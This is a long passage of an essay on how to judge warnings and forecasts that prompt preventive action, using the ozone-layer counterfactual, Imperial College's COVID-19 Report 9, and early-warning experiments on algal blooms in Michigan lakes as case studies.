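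People's responses are much harder to simulate. In the world avoided, an ozone hole opens over the Arctic by 2020, but the chemical industry keeps growing for another 45 years. Governments would surely have stepped in at some point. So the 67% figure is an estimate of what that much chlorine would do to the atmosphere, and a poor estimate of what would have happened if the Montreal talks had failed.

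The simulation leaves out the warning as well as the treaty, because Newman and colleagues assumed that nobody had raised the alarm in 1974. Consumers and governments actually turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, long before the Montreal Protocol. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty may largely have written down cuts that countries were already willing to make. If they are right, some of the credit usually given to the treaty belongs to the warning, which made countries willing to act. How the credit is divided doesn't affect whether the alarm was sound. That depends on chemistry, specifically on whether unrestricted emissions would have destroyed much of the ozone layer.

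### Evidence from the laboratory and from Antarctica

Chemists can measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine reacts with ozone, and the model uses a standard compilation of such measurements. They have also observed the reaction in the atmosphere. In August and September 1987, a NASA research aircraft flew repeatedly from southern Chile into the air over Antarctica, carrying instruments built by the Harvard chemist James Anderson and others. By mid-September, chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose steeply at the edge of the hole, and ozone fell in the same place.

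In 1996 James Russell and colleagues used satellite measurements of fluorine and chlorine compounds to show that CFCs and similar industrial gases supplied most of the chlorine in the stratosphere. Fluorine works as a tracer because CFCs contain it and it has no comparable natural source at that height. Some sceptics accepted that chlorine destroys ozone but blamed volcanoes and sea salt for the chlorine. This was a reasonable objection, because both release far more chlorine than the CFC industry did, but rain washes most of it out before it can reach the stratosphere.

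The ozone case also differs from Y2K because serious harm occurred before people acted. The Antarctic hole opened while emissions were still largely uncontrolled, so the years before 1987 are a kind of untreated comparison, and the hole is evidence that at least part of the threat was real.

The Antarctic hole is weaker evidence of the forecasters' skill than it sounds, because nobody had predicted it. They were right about the cause of ozone loss but badly underestimated its effect over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland expected a gradual loss, and the models of the early 1980s left out the reactions on icy cloud particles that make the Antarctic loss so severe. Scientists added those reactions after 1985. The model used by Newman and colleagues reproduces the hole, including the complete loss of ozone at around 20 km that balloon instruments have measured, but that is to be expected of a model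 built after the event.

The global estimate holds up better. Newman and colleagues cite a 1979 report that predicted an ozone loss of 15% to 18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. Their own simulation reaches 17% in 2020, when the upper stratosphere contains about 9 parts per billion of chlorine, some of which was there before 1980. The two figures are fairly close, despite the thirty years of research between them. Unlike most Y2K forecasts, the 1979 prediction tied a stated amount of harm to a stated amount of its cause, so the treaty did not make it false.

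### Finding the recovery behind the weather

The best test of the models came after governments acted, because the models had to predict the recovery before anyone could see it. If chlorine caused the damage, removing it should bring the ozone back, but the treaty should make little difference if the cause was something else.

Chlorine has fallen as expected. In the model run with the treaty, total chlorine peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by about 0.8% a year. Satellites measured about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006, and the level was falling at the same rate. By late 2025, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*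 (2025).

Ozone is harder to read, because the weather changes it so much from year to year. The last two holes illustrate the problem:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 7.2 million square miles | 9.6 million square miles |
| Rank | fifth smallest since 1992 | seventh largest in 48 years |
| Estimated extra area with chlorine at its level around 2000 | more than 1 million square miles | 1 to 2 million square miles |

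WMO (2026) reported that the ozone missing from the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. A year later the hole was a third larger, although the chlorine had hardly changed. NOAA (2026) attributed the growth to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica and so allows ozone-destroying clouds to form. The average area changed by 2.4 million square miles in that one year, more than the estimated effect of 25 years of falling chlorine. The difference between the two years is therefore mostly due to weather, and neither year's hole is good evidence for or against the treaty.

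Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025) by borrowing a method that climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. They first used model simulations to find the pattern that falling chlorine should produce, meaning how much ozone should return at each height and in each month. They then used simulations to estimate how often natural variation alone would produce a similar pattern. Finally, they looked for the pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards.

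The expected pattern of ozone recovery appeared in the observations. It was clearest in the record up to 2018, which showed with 95% confidence that natural variation did not explain it. A pattern across many heights and months is much harder to produce by chance than a small hole in one year, since a warm spring may shrink the hole but is unlikely to restore ozone at the expected heights in the expected months. The result still concerns only the beginning of a recovery. Several large holes followed in the early 2020s, which is presumably why the observations did not keep moving closer to the expected pattern.

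The rest of the recovery is a prediction that could still turn out wrong. An international panel assesses the science every four years. In 2022 it expected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The panel's next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of 2026.

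The recovery is limited evidence about the world avoided because it tests the model only over the range of chlorine that the real atmosphere has experienced. Newman and colleagues measured this as effective chlorine, which counts each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms because bromine destroys ozone so efficiently. The real atmosphere peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion. The simulated one reached 11.5 in 2020 and 29.6 in 2050, about seven times the real peak. It is about as certain as a counterfactual claim can be that unrestricted CFCs would have done serious damage. The 17% loss by 2020 is a moderate extrapolation from well-tested chemistry. The loss of two-thirds by 2065, with its sudden collapse in the tropics, depends on conditions that no one has observed, so it deserves less confidence than the other two claims.

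### CFC-11 and what happens when the action lapses

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that somebody was apparently again making CFC-11, one of the main gases the treaty had banned. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have been falling steadily, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25%, and that the increase probably came from eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

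This lapse amounted to only a few per cent of the CFC-11 that the world emitted in the late 1980s, too little to test the link between chlorine and ozone. It is better evidence about whether industry would have dropped CFCs without a treaty once substitutes existed. Decades after the substitutes arrived, some manufacturers broke the law to use CFC-11, most likely because it was a cheap way to make insulating foam. Without a ban, presumably many more would have used it.

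The episode was also a small example of a self-defeating warning. Scientists warned that continued emissions would delay the recovery, the emissions stopped, and most of the delay will not happen. Nobody calls the warning a false alarm, because air measurements showed that emissions had risen, where they came from, and that they then stopped.

Other emissions are legal because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, known as feedstocks, in making other products. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline, but feedstock emissions have not followed those assumptions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the recovery by up to a decade.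 If the ozone layer misses its recovery dates for this reason, the delay will not mean that the chemistry was wrong. Forecasters can show this only if they keep measuring the emissions, since otherwise they could blame any disappointing result on incomplete action.

### When a simulated comparison deserves trust

Anyone can write a simulation in which inaction leads to disaster, so a simulation is evidence only to the extent that its parts have been tested independently. For ozone, the mechanism of ozone loss passed tests that did not depend on the forecast. Chemists measured the reactions in laboratories, and pilots flew through the air where they were happening. A model that only extended a past trend would not have had this support, and it would have missed both the tropical collapse and the Antarctic hole.

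The inputs need measuring too. Stations around the world record how much of each gas is in the air, so scientists do not have to rely on what companies and governments report, as the CFC-11 case showed. Future production was the one important input that nobody could measure, and it is the weakest part of the world avoided. Epidemics are harder to model because the behaviour that is most important to predict changes as people react to the news. In ozone models, human behaviour affects the results only through emissions, and forecasts do not change the chemistry.

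Finally, the model has to make predictions that can still turn out wrong after people have acted. Unlike a homeopath with a cold remedy, the ozone scientists made such predictions. They said how chlorine and ozone should change under the treaty, at which heights and in which months. A model of how people lose skills that they hand over to AI would need similar predictions, such as how quickly the skills return when people take the work back.

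Such predictions are of little use unless someone keeps checking them. In September 2026, WMO warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery as the global monitoring network shrinks (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The Antarctic forecast covers another forty years, and without the instruments scientists could not tell whether a slow recovery was caused by the weather or by another illegal factory.

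## COVID-19 forecasts: people who act before they are told to

On 16 March 2020, as the first wave of COVID-19 reached Britain, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published an estimate that the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, is usually known as Report 9 of Imperial College London's COVID-19 team. People can see an epidemic and react to it for themselves, unlike ozone loss, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the warning.

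Ferguson and colleagues simulated individuals who lived in households, went to school or work, and infected some of the people they met. The researchers assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. If nobody changed their habits, the virus would infect 81% of the population, and demand for intensive-care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

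Imperial College London's Report 9 modelled a scenario in which the government imposed no measures and people did not change their behaviour. The report called this scenario unlikely in the sentence that introduced it, and said elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour without any government order. But it gave no estimate for that case. In its simulation, people changed their behaviour only by complying with a policy. Under one policy, for example, 70% of households would isolate a member who fell ill. The report compared every policy with the scenario in which nobody reacts, so a reader could easily credit the whole difference to policy.

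### Was Report 9 a failed prediction?

The 510,000 figure was Report 9's projection of deaths if nobody reacted to the epidemic. People did react, and far fewer died that spring, but critics have cited the figure as a failed prediction ever since. Report 9 was an action-conditional forecast, with separate estimates for what would happen with and without action. With the best package of milder measures, it projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain. With the strictest package, which the government would tighten and relax as intensive-care units filled and emptied, it projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the government stepped in.

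The forecast for the strictest package is the fairest one to check because it comes closest to what the government did. It was too low, whereas critics of Report 9 usually allege that its forecasts were too high. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) gives figures that imply about 48,000 people died in the first wave in England alone. One likely reason for the error is that the virus spread faster than the team assumed. Some of the same researchers later estimated that each early case in Europe had infected about 3.8 other people.

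Some critics also doubted the code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the results tables. CODECHECK, a service that checks whether published code gives the published results, issued a certificate for them. The certificate is good evidence that the numbers follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions were right.

### The "prevention paradox" in Germany

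Germany's first wave was comparatively mild, and some Germans concluded that the restrictions had been unnecessary. Christian Drosten, the virologist the German government consulted most often, helped popularise the name "prevention paradox" for this reaction. This is the preparedness paradox, which differs from the prevention paradox Rose described. Spinney interviewed Drosten for The Guardian in April 2020 (*Christian Drosten*, 2020). The paradox was keeping him awake at night at the time, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Germany’s leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the ‘prevention paradox’* (2020).

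A year later the philosopher Markus Gabriel attacked the argument in the newspaper WELT, in *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021). Forecasters had warned of more than 100,000 infections a day and a complete collapse of the health system before Germany passed the "federal emergency brake", a package of restrictions, in April 2021. Neither happened. Gabriel complained that defenders of the forecasts could invoke the paradox whatever the outcome, and that they had no evidence that the alarming models had changed anyone's behaviour. He added that infections were also falling in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, which a German law could not have affected.

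The comparison with other countries is the right kind of evidence, and it suggests that German infections might well have fallen without the law. It is weaker evidence that the threat was exaggerated, because those countries also had restrictions and vaccination campaigns, and Germans may have become more careful before the law took effect. Gabriel's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Anyone who says a forecast defeated itself has to show that people acted because of the forecast and would not have done the same after seeing news from the hospitals.

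### Where the figure of 3.1 million came from

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (June 2020), Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues estimated that interventions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May. They worked backwards from deaths because testing had missed most infections. For instance, if 1% of infected people die about three weeks after infection, 100 deaths today imply about 10,000 infections three weeks ago. They then estimated the reproduction number from these infections. This is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when it is below 1.

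To explain why the reproduction number fell, they assumed that it could change only on the dates when a government introduced one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, telling sick people to isolate, closing schools, banning public events, or imposing a lockdown. They also assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the last one introduced in each country could have an extra effect. Any fall in transmission therefore had to count as the effect of a government measure. If people stopped going to restaurants a week before the lockdown because they were frightened, the model had no separate term for that change.

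On these assumptions, the reproduction number fell by 82%, from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and lockdown alone cut transmission by 81%. To estimate the deaths averted, Flaxman and colleagues ran the model again with the reproduction number held at its starting level, and subtracted the deaths in the first run from those in the second. This is the same "nobody reacts" comparison as in Report 9. Their range of 2.8 to 3.5 million deaths averted does not include uncertainty about whether people would have reacted without being told to.

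They described the scenario as illustrative and acknowledged that transmission would have fallen even without government measures. Leaving this out makes the estimate too high, though leaving out overwhelmed hospitals would make it too low. Others used the number less carefully. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

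### What Sweden did to the model

Of the 11 countries, only Sweden did not lock down, yet transmission fell there too. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* that the model attributed a 71% cut in transmission to Sweden's ban on public events, but a cut of less than 2% to such bans in the other ten countries. They suspected that the model attributed most of the fall to whichever measure came last, which was the ban in Sweden and lockdown in the other countries.

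To test this, they re-ran the original code with slightly different definitions of the measures. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, so either could count as the date of the ban on public events. It also moved older students online but kept younger children in class, which could count as closing schools or not. Each choice changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the reduction in spread to that measure. Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures as a whole had reduced the spread, but argued that governments had introduced them too close together for anyone to tell how much each had contributed.

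In their reply to Soltesz and colleagues, Flaxman and colleagues admitted they could have been more explicit about Sweden, where people had relied on voluntary distancing. But they had wanted to find what worked in most countries, and lockdown was still most likely the most effective measure when they pooled the data in other ways. The probability ranged from 76% in the version their critics had used to 100% in the version they now preferred.

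They also tested the model on simulated epidemics. They gave one measure a strong effect and the rest weak ones, and added a hidden influence on transmission to represent spontaneous changes in behaviour. The model still identified the strong measure. This is reassuring about the programming and timing, but the test was easier than the real problem because the hidden influence began on a random date. In the real epidemic, fear grew as deaths rose, which was also when governments acted. A model that doesn't measure fear will probably attribute its effect to the government orders.

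Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, added that transmission also falls as fewer people remain who can be infected. That effect was probably small in spring 2020, so voluntary caution is the more serious omission. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 3.2% to 4% of the population had caught the virus by early May, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their figure for that country. If people mixed evenly, that level of infection would have lowered the reproduction number by only about 4%.

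### Shoppers on both sides of a state line

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, separated the effect of fear from the effect of government orders. They used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count customers at 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on different sides of a state or county boundary. Illinois, for example, ordered people to stay at home from 20 March, while neighbouring Wisconsin waited until the following week. Iowa never issued an order, so customers in Davenport, Iowa, could still go out while those in nearby Moline, Illinois, had been told to stay at home. People on both sides of a boundary faced much the same news and outbreak, so any difference in customer numbers between similar businesses should be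 due to the order.

Customer visits fell by about 60%, but the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. Comparing weeks with and without an order had made it seem that orders cut visits by about half. Most of that apparent effect disappeared when Goolsbee and Syverson compared neighbouring places in the same week, because people had become afraid at the same time as the orders began. The result was almost the same whether the neighbouring place acted late or never acted. Visits fell by 8% when orders began and rose by about 5% when they ended. Customers also avoided busy shops more than quiet ones, as frightened people would. The Becker Friedman Institute reported that the two economists later studied two further periods and again found that orders had only a modest effect.

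Orders may have done more against the virus than these figures suggest, for two reasons. An order in Illinois may have alarmed people in Iowa, and that spillover would shrink the measured difference. A small effect on visits can also have a large effect on an epidemic. Report 9 started from a reproduction number of 2.4 infections per case. If risky contacts fell exactly in line with shop visits, which is unrealistic, a voluntary fall of 53% would bring that number down to 1.13, and the epidemic would keep growing. The extra 7 points from orders would bring it to 0.96, and the epidemic would shrink. After ten rounds of infection, or about nine weeks, new infections would have more than tripled in the first case and fallen by a third in the second.

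Syverson allowed that lockdowns could still be useful. In Chicago Booth's research digest *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, he pointed out that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They give too little weight to the people they might infect, so there is a case for restricting contact beyond what they would choose.

### Three ways to imagine the world without the warning

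"What would have happened otherwise?" can mean at least three things here. It can ask what would have happened if nobody had reacted, if people had reacted to the threat but governments had made no policy, or if the forecasters had kept quiet. In the last case, people and governments would still have seen the hospitals filling up, and would probably have acted later. The invented numbers below describe a country where forecasters warned of 500,000 deaths if nobody reacted, the government locked down, and 40,000 people died.

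| Imagined world (invented numbers) | Deaths | Deaths avoided in the real world by comparison | What earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 500,000 | 460,000 | Everything that people and the government did |
| People react, but there is no policy | 150,000 | 110,000 | The policy |
| Nobody publishes the warning | 60,000 | 20,000 | The warning |

The forecast in this example was exactly right, even though less than a tenth of the predicted deaths occurred. It predicted 500,000 deaths under conditions that did not come about, so the actual toll of 40,000 does not show that it was wrong. Crediting the warning with saving 460,000 lives would overstate its effect by a factor of 23, because most of those people would have lived without it. The accuracy of a forecast is a separate question from how much good it did. If the government had been about to lock down on the same day anyway,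 the forecast would have been just as accurate, but the warning would have saved nobody.

Each comparison also needs its own evidence. For the first, researchers need to know how the virus spreads and how often it kills. For the second, they need data from places where people faced the threat without orders, such as Sweden or Iowa. Neither kind of evidence helps much with the third, because people in Sweden and Iowa had heard the warnings too. To judge what a warning achieved, researchers need to find out what decision-makers were planning before they read it and what they would have learned without it.

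A warning does the most good when people cannot see the threat for themselves. Without Molina and Rowland's warning, hardly anyone would have had a reason to give up spray cans in the 1970s. By the time Report 9 came out, people had already seen Italy's hospitals on the news. Companies that adopt AI may likewise become cautious after seeing a competitor's mistakes, whether or not anyone has warned them.

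### The week before the British lockdown

In its November 2025 report on the government's decisions, Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). It also concluded that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*). The inquiry said the lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter or even unnecessary if ministers had introduced restrictions sooner.

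The earlier date in that comparison is 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, so the estimate gives a rough idea of how many lives the warning may have saved. The 23,000 deaths were 48% of the first wave's total, so locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved the toll. By the same arithmetic, locking down a week later would have nearly doubled it, adding about 44,000 deaths. If Report 9 brought the lockdown forward by a week, it saved roughly that many lives in England, though probably fewer, since people would have become more careful as deaths mounted. If ministers would have locked down on 23 March regardless, the lockdown's timing saved no lives that can be credited to the report. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed British policy in the preceding weeks, so some influence is likely, but that does not show how much earlier the lockdown came as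 a result.

UnHerd (2025) accused the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdown, objected that it had presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, February 2026). They have a point about the 23,000 figure. It came from a model by Ferguson's own team, so the people who gave the warning also estimated the harm from ignoring it. The estimate also depends on how much people were already doing voluntarily in the week before the lockdown.

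The broader claim that restrictions saved lives is better supported. Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures had reduced the spread, and even Gabriel called it a truism that people who never meet cannot infect each other. Researchers still disagree about how much the orders added to the precautions that frightened people were already taking, and the estimates depend heavily on how each model handles voluntary caution.

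## Algal blooms in experimental lakes: acting on the alarm in one lake and not in another

Researchers can act on a warning in one lake and ignore it in another, a comparison nobody could make with the forecasts for Britain in spring 2020. In 2015 the ecologist Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised two small lakes to make algae bloom, stopped fertilising one when an alarm went off, and carried on with the other. They were watching for cyanobacteria, which live much like algae and can poison fish, livestock and people. The alarm relied on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

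### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

At a tipping point, a little more pressure abruptly shifts a system to a different state. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) illustrates this with a model of phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. Phosphorus washes into a lake from the land and leaves the water by flowing out or sinking to the bottom. The more phosphorus the water contains, the faster it leaves. But the sediment also releases phosphorus back into the water, and this release rises steeply once the water contains a lot.

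Suppose a storm washes a little extra phosphorus into a lake. In a clean lake, the extra phosphorus speeds up the losses and hardly affects the sediment, so the lake soon returns to normal. In a lake that already receives a lot, it also makes the sediment release more, which cancels part of the loss and slows the recovery. At the tipping point the two effects cancel completely and the lake does not recover. In the model this happens when about 1 gram of phosphorus per square metre enters each year. Once the lake has tipped, the input would have to fall below about 0.52 grams to restore clear water, because between the two values the lake can stay in either state.

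Weather disturbs a real lake all the time, so ecologists can rarely watch it recover from a single shock. They look instead for traces of slow recovery in a series of measurements. In the simplest description, today's departure from normal is some share of yesterday's plus a new random disturbance:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *φy*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *y* is the departure from normal, *e* is the new disturbance and *φ* is the share of an old disturbance left a day later. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that *φ* equals exp(−*α*) for daily measurements, where *α* is the restoring rate, or how strongly the system returns to normal. As *α* falls towards zero, *φ* rises towards 1.

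This makes each measurement more like the one before it, so the autocorrelation, which is *φ* in this equation, rises. It also makes old disturbances accumulate before they fade, so the variance rises to 1/(1 − *φ*²) times the variance of the daily disturbances.

| Share left after a day (*φ*) | Share left after a week | Variance, as a multiple of the daily disturbances' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.3 |
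| 0.8 | 21% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 10.3 |

The argument hardly depends on what the system is made of, so climate scientists look for the same signals, and some people have proposed looking for them in human skills. The signals can also mislead. A stormy month raises the variance of a healthy lake, and a lake pushed too fast may tip before the signals appear. Ecologists therefore like to compare the lake with a second one nearby that has the same weather.

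### Stopping the fertiliser in Peter Lake

An earlier experiment, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, had shown that the signals can appear in a whole lake. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to a lake full of smaller fish. Measurements of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, gave warning more than a year before the bass had finished taking over the food web. The researchers did not try to stop the change, so they did not learn whether anyone could have stopped it after the warning.

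Pace and colleagues tested that in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017). They used Peter Lake (2.7 hectares) and Paul Lake (1.7 hectares) in northern Michigan, which were two halves of one hourglass-shaped lake until researchers separated them with an earth dike. Water flows from Paul into Peter, so fertiliser added to Peter should not reach Paul.

From 1 June 2015 the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day. The daily phosphorus dose was small, at 3 milligrams per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake. They left Paul Lake unfertilised and fertilised a third lake throughout. They had set limits for the warning indicators in advance, so nobody could decide afterwards what counted as an alarm. The indicators in Peter Lake crossed those limits, and the team stopped fertilising it on 29 June.

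Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH in Peter Lake then quickly fell to levels like those in Paul Lake. The third lake had a large bloom. Pace said the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai, 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*). Stephen Carpenter, a co-author, said the warning time ranged from two to about six weeks, while earlier methods gave only a few days (WisContext, 2016, *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms*).

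Peter Lake's record alone would look like a false alarm. But the third lake, the untreated comparison, did bloom, which makes it more likely that stopping the fertiliser prevented a bloom in Peter Lake.

### How much one rescued lake proves

The comparison is still between single lakes, and lakes differ. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier summer in which Peter Lake and the brown-stained Tuesday Lake received the same daily dose. Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days, and both variability and autocorrelation had risen more than 55 days beforehand. Tuesday Lake never had a cyanobacterial bloom. Its autocorrelation rose after about two weeks, but its variability did not rise significantly until day 80.

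The researchers counted this as one correct forecast of a bloom and one correct forecast of no bloom. The second forecast depends on reading the two signals together, because autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm. The experiment also shows that Peter Lake itself could bloom at that dose if the fertiliser kept coming, so the evidence for a real threat there in 2015 does not come only from a different lake.

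*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) reports blooms in five of six such experiments. On that record, about one fertilised lake in six stays clear without intervention, so a single lake that stays clear after intervention could be due to luck. At least one indicator gave warning 1 to 57 days before each bloom. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a single indicator, because the team tracked several, and tracking more makes it likelier that one will rise by chance.

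Some of the algae in Peter Lake were probably declining before anyone intervened. Batt and colleagues later analysed automatic chlorophyll readings from the 2015 experiment and found that chlorophyll in the lake had peaked between about 9 and 19 June and was already low when the fertilising stopped. Both this analysis and the original one may be right, because chlorophyll comes from all kinds of algae, while the original analysis used other measurements, including a pigment typical of cyanobacteria.

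The experiment is much better evidence that stopping the fertiliser worked than that the alarm was needed. The researchers never stopped fertilising a lake on a date unrelated to an alarm, and stopping would presumably have helped on most dates. Pace told Samarrai that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings. A stronger test would use many lakes and randomly choose which alarms people act on, much as some hospitals have randomly withheld alerts.

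Pace and colleagues could also stop the cause overnight, because they were adding the nutrients themselves. Most lake managers face runoff from many farms and lawns. Contamin and Ellison (2009) had already asked whether warnings come early enough to overcome a system's inertia, its tendency to keep moving towards the tipping point after people act. Carpenter told WisContext that the method might not save large lakes with many sources of nutrients. He thought it more useful for drinking-water reservoirs, whose managers could temporarily switch to another supply.

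### False alarms in fertilised and ordinary lakes

Researchers can measure how often the indicators raise false alarms only by running them on lakes that are not heading for a bloom. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pooled experiments with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on variability were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in lakes being pushed towards a bloom as in lakes that were not, but alarms based on autocorrelation were no more frequent. This is a concern because Batt and colleagues name rising autocorrelation as the signal that led the team to stop fertilising Peter Lake.

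Even the better indicator would often be wrong where blooms are uncommon. If a lake is heading for a bloom in one week out of ten, an alarm that is 2.5 times as likely in those weeks as in other weeks would be correct about 22% of the times it sounds. An alarm that is 8.3 times as likely would be correct about 48% of the time.

Results from ordinary lakes are mixed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) tested a range of indicators on plankton records from around the world and found that most did no better than chance. One reason is that few of the abrupt changes in those lakes were the kind of tipping point that slowing down precedes. *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reported more success in eight American lakes. Indicators based on how much oxygen the lake's organisms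 produce and use detected 86% of blooms, although water temperature and chlorophyll were better guides. A fixed alarm threshold detected more blooms than a test for a rising trend, with fewer false alarms. The slowing-down signals are real in lakes that researchers push steadily towards a bloom, but there is not yet good reason to trust them in a lake where nobody has checked how well they perform.

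### 188 correct alarms for about 31 events

Comparing with an untreated case can also mislead when an action only postpones the harm. In *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events*, Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015) simulated a chain of 100 connected units, each behaving a little like a nerve cell. The units usually fluctuate gently, but occasionally one fires and the activity spreads along the chain, as in a seizure. They called this an extreme event, and without intervention one happened about every 6,500 time units.

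Their alarm searched past data for the pattern most like the present one and predicted that the same thing would happen next. It did not use slowing down. Every 10 time units, it forecast the next 30. If it predicted that an event would start, the program gave a small nudge to the unit where it predicted the event, and sometimes to one or two others.

The simulation ran for 204,000 time units without an extreme event. The program predicted 262, of which Bialonski and colleagues counted 188 as correct and 74 as false. Each time the program nudged the system, they also ran a copy from the same moment without the nudge, and they counted the alarm as correct if the event occurred in the copy. Real forecasters can't make this comparison, and it should have settled which alarms were correct.

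Yet a chain left alone for that long would have had only about 31 events. Bialonski and colleagues explain the extra alarms, which came in clusters, by noting that a nudge sometimes only delayed an event, so the system soon headed for it again and set off another alarm. Each of the 188 alarms was correct, in that an event was about to happen unless the program acted, but counting them as 188 events prevented would exaggerate the benefit about sixfold.

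The mistake comes from mixing two counterfactuals. The copy shows what would happen if the programme held back once, after all its earlier nudges, which is the right test of an individual alarm. To judge the whole programme, the right comparison is the figure of 31, which shows what would happen if it never acted. By that test the programme still did very well, with no events instead of about 31.

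A lake manager could make the same mistake by killing the algae every fortnight while fertiliser kept flowing in. Each alarm might be correct, and by the end of the summer the manager could claim to have prevented six blooms, when the lake would have had only one if left alone. Pace and colleagues avoided this by stopping the fertiliser that caused the blooms.

The simulation also shows how rare events raise the share of alarms that are false. Only 0.4% of the program's 20,401 forecasts were false alarms, but real events were so rare that these made up 28% of all its alarms.

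### Forecasts with a deadline

Du Plessis and colleagues, who work mainly on climate tipping points, argue that forecasters should say whether a system will tip within a fixed period, so that others can check the forecast. They describe how to make such a forecast from a slowing-down signal. The forecaster estimates the restoring rate over recent data, extends its trend to the end of the period, and predicts tipping if the result falls below a chosen threshold.

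The forecast depends on what kind of tipping point the lake is approaching. In the phosphorus model, the square of the restoring rate should fall in a straight line as the lake nears the tipping point. The blooms in Peter Lake probably resemble another kind, in which the numbers of algae and the tiny animals that eat them begin to rise and fall in cycles. For that kind, the rate itself should fall in a straight line. Suppose the rate has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 a day over the past 30 days. It would reach zero in about 53 days on the first assumption and in 120 days on the second. A forecaster asked whether the lake will tip within 60 days would therefore answer yes on the first assumption and no on the second.

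Both answers also assume that the pressure keeps growing as before. Stopping the fertiliser breaks that assumption, so a clear lake afterwards does not refute the forecast. The forecaster should state the condition, for example "a bloom within 60 days if fertilising continues at this rate". The forecast is then action-conditional, like those in Report 9, and somebody can check it in a lake where fertilising continues.

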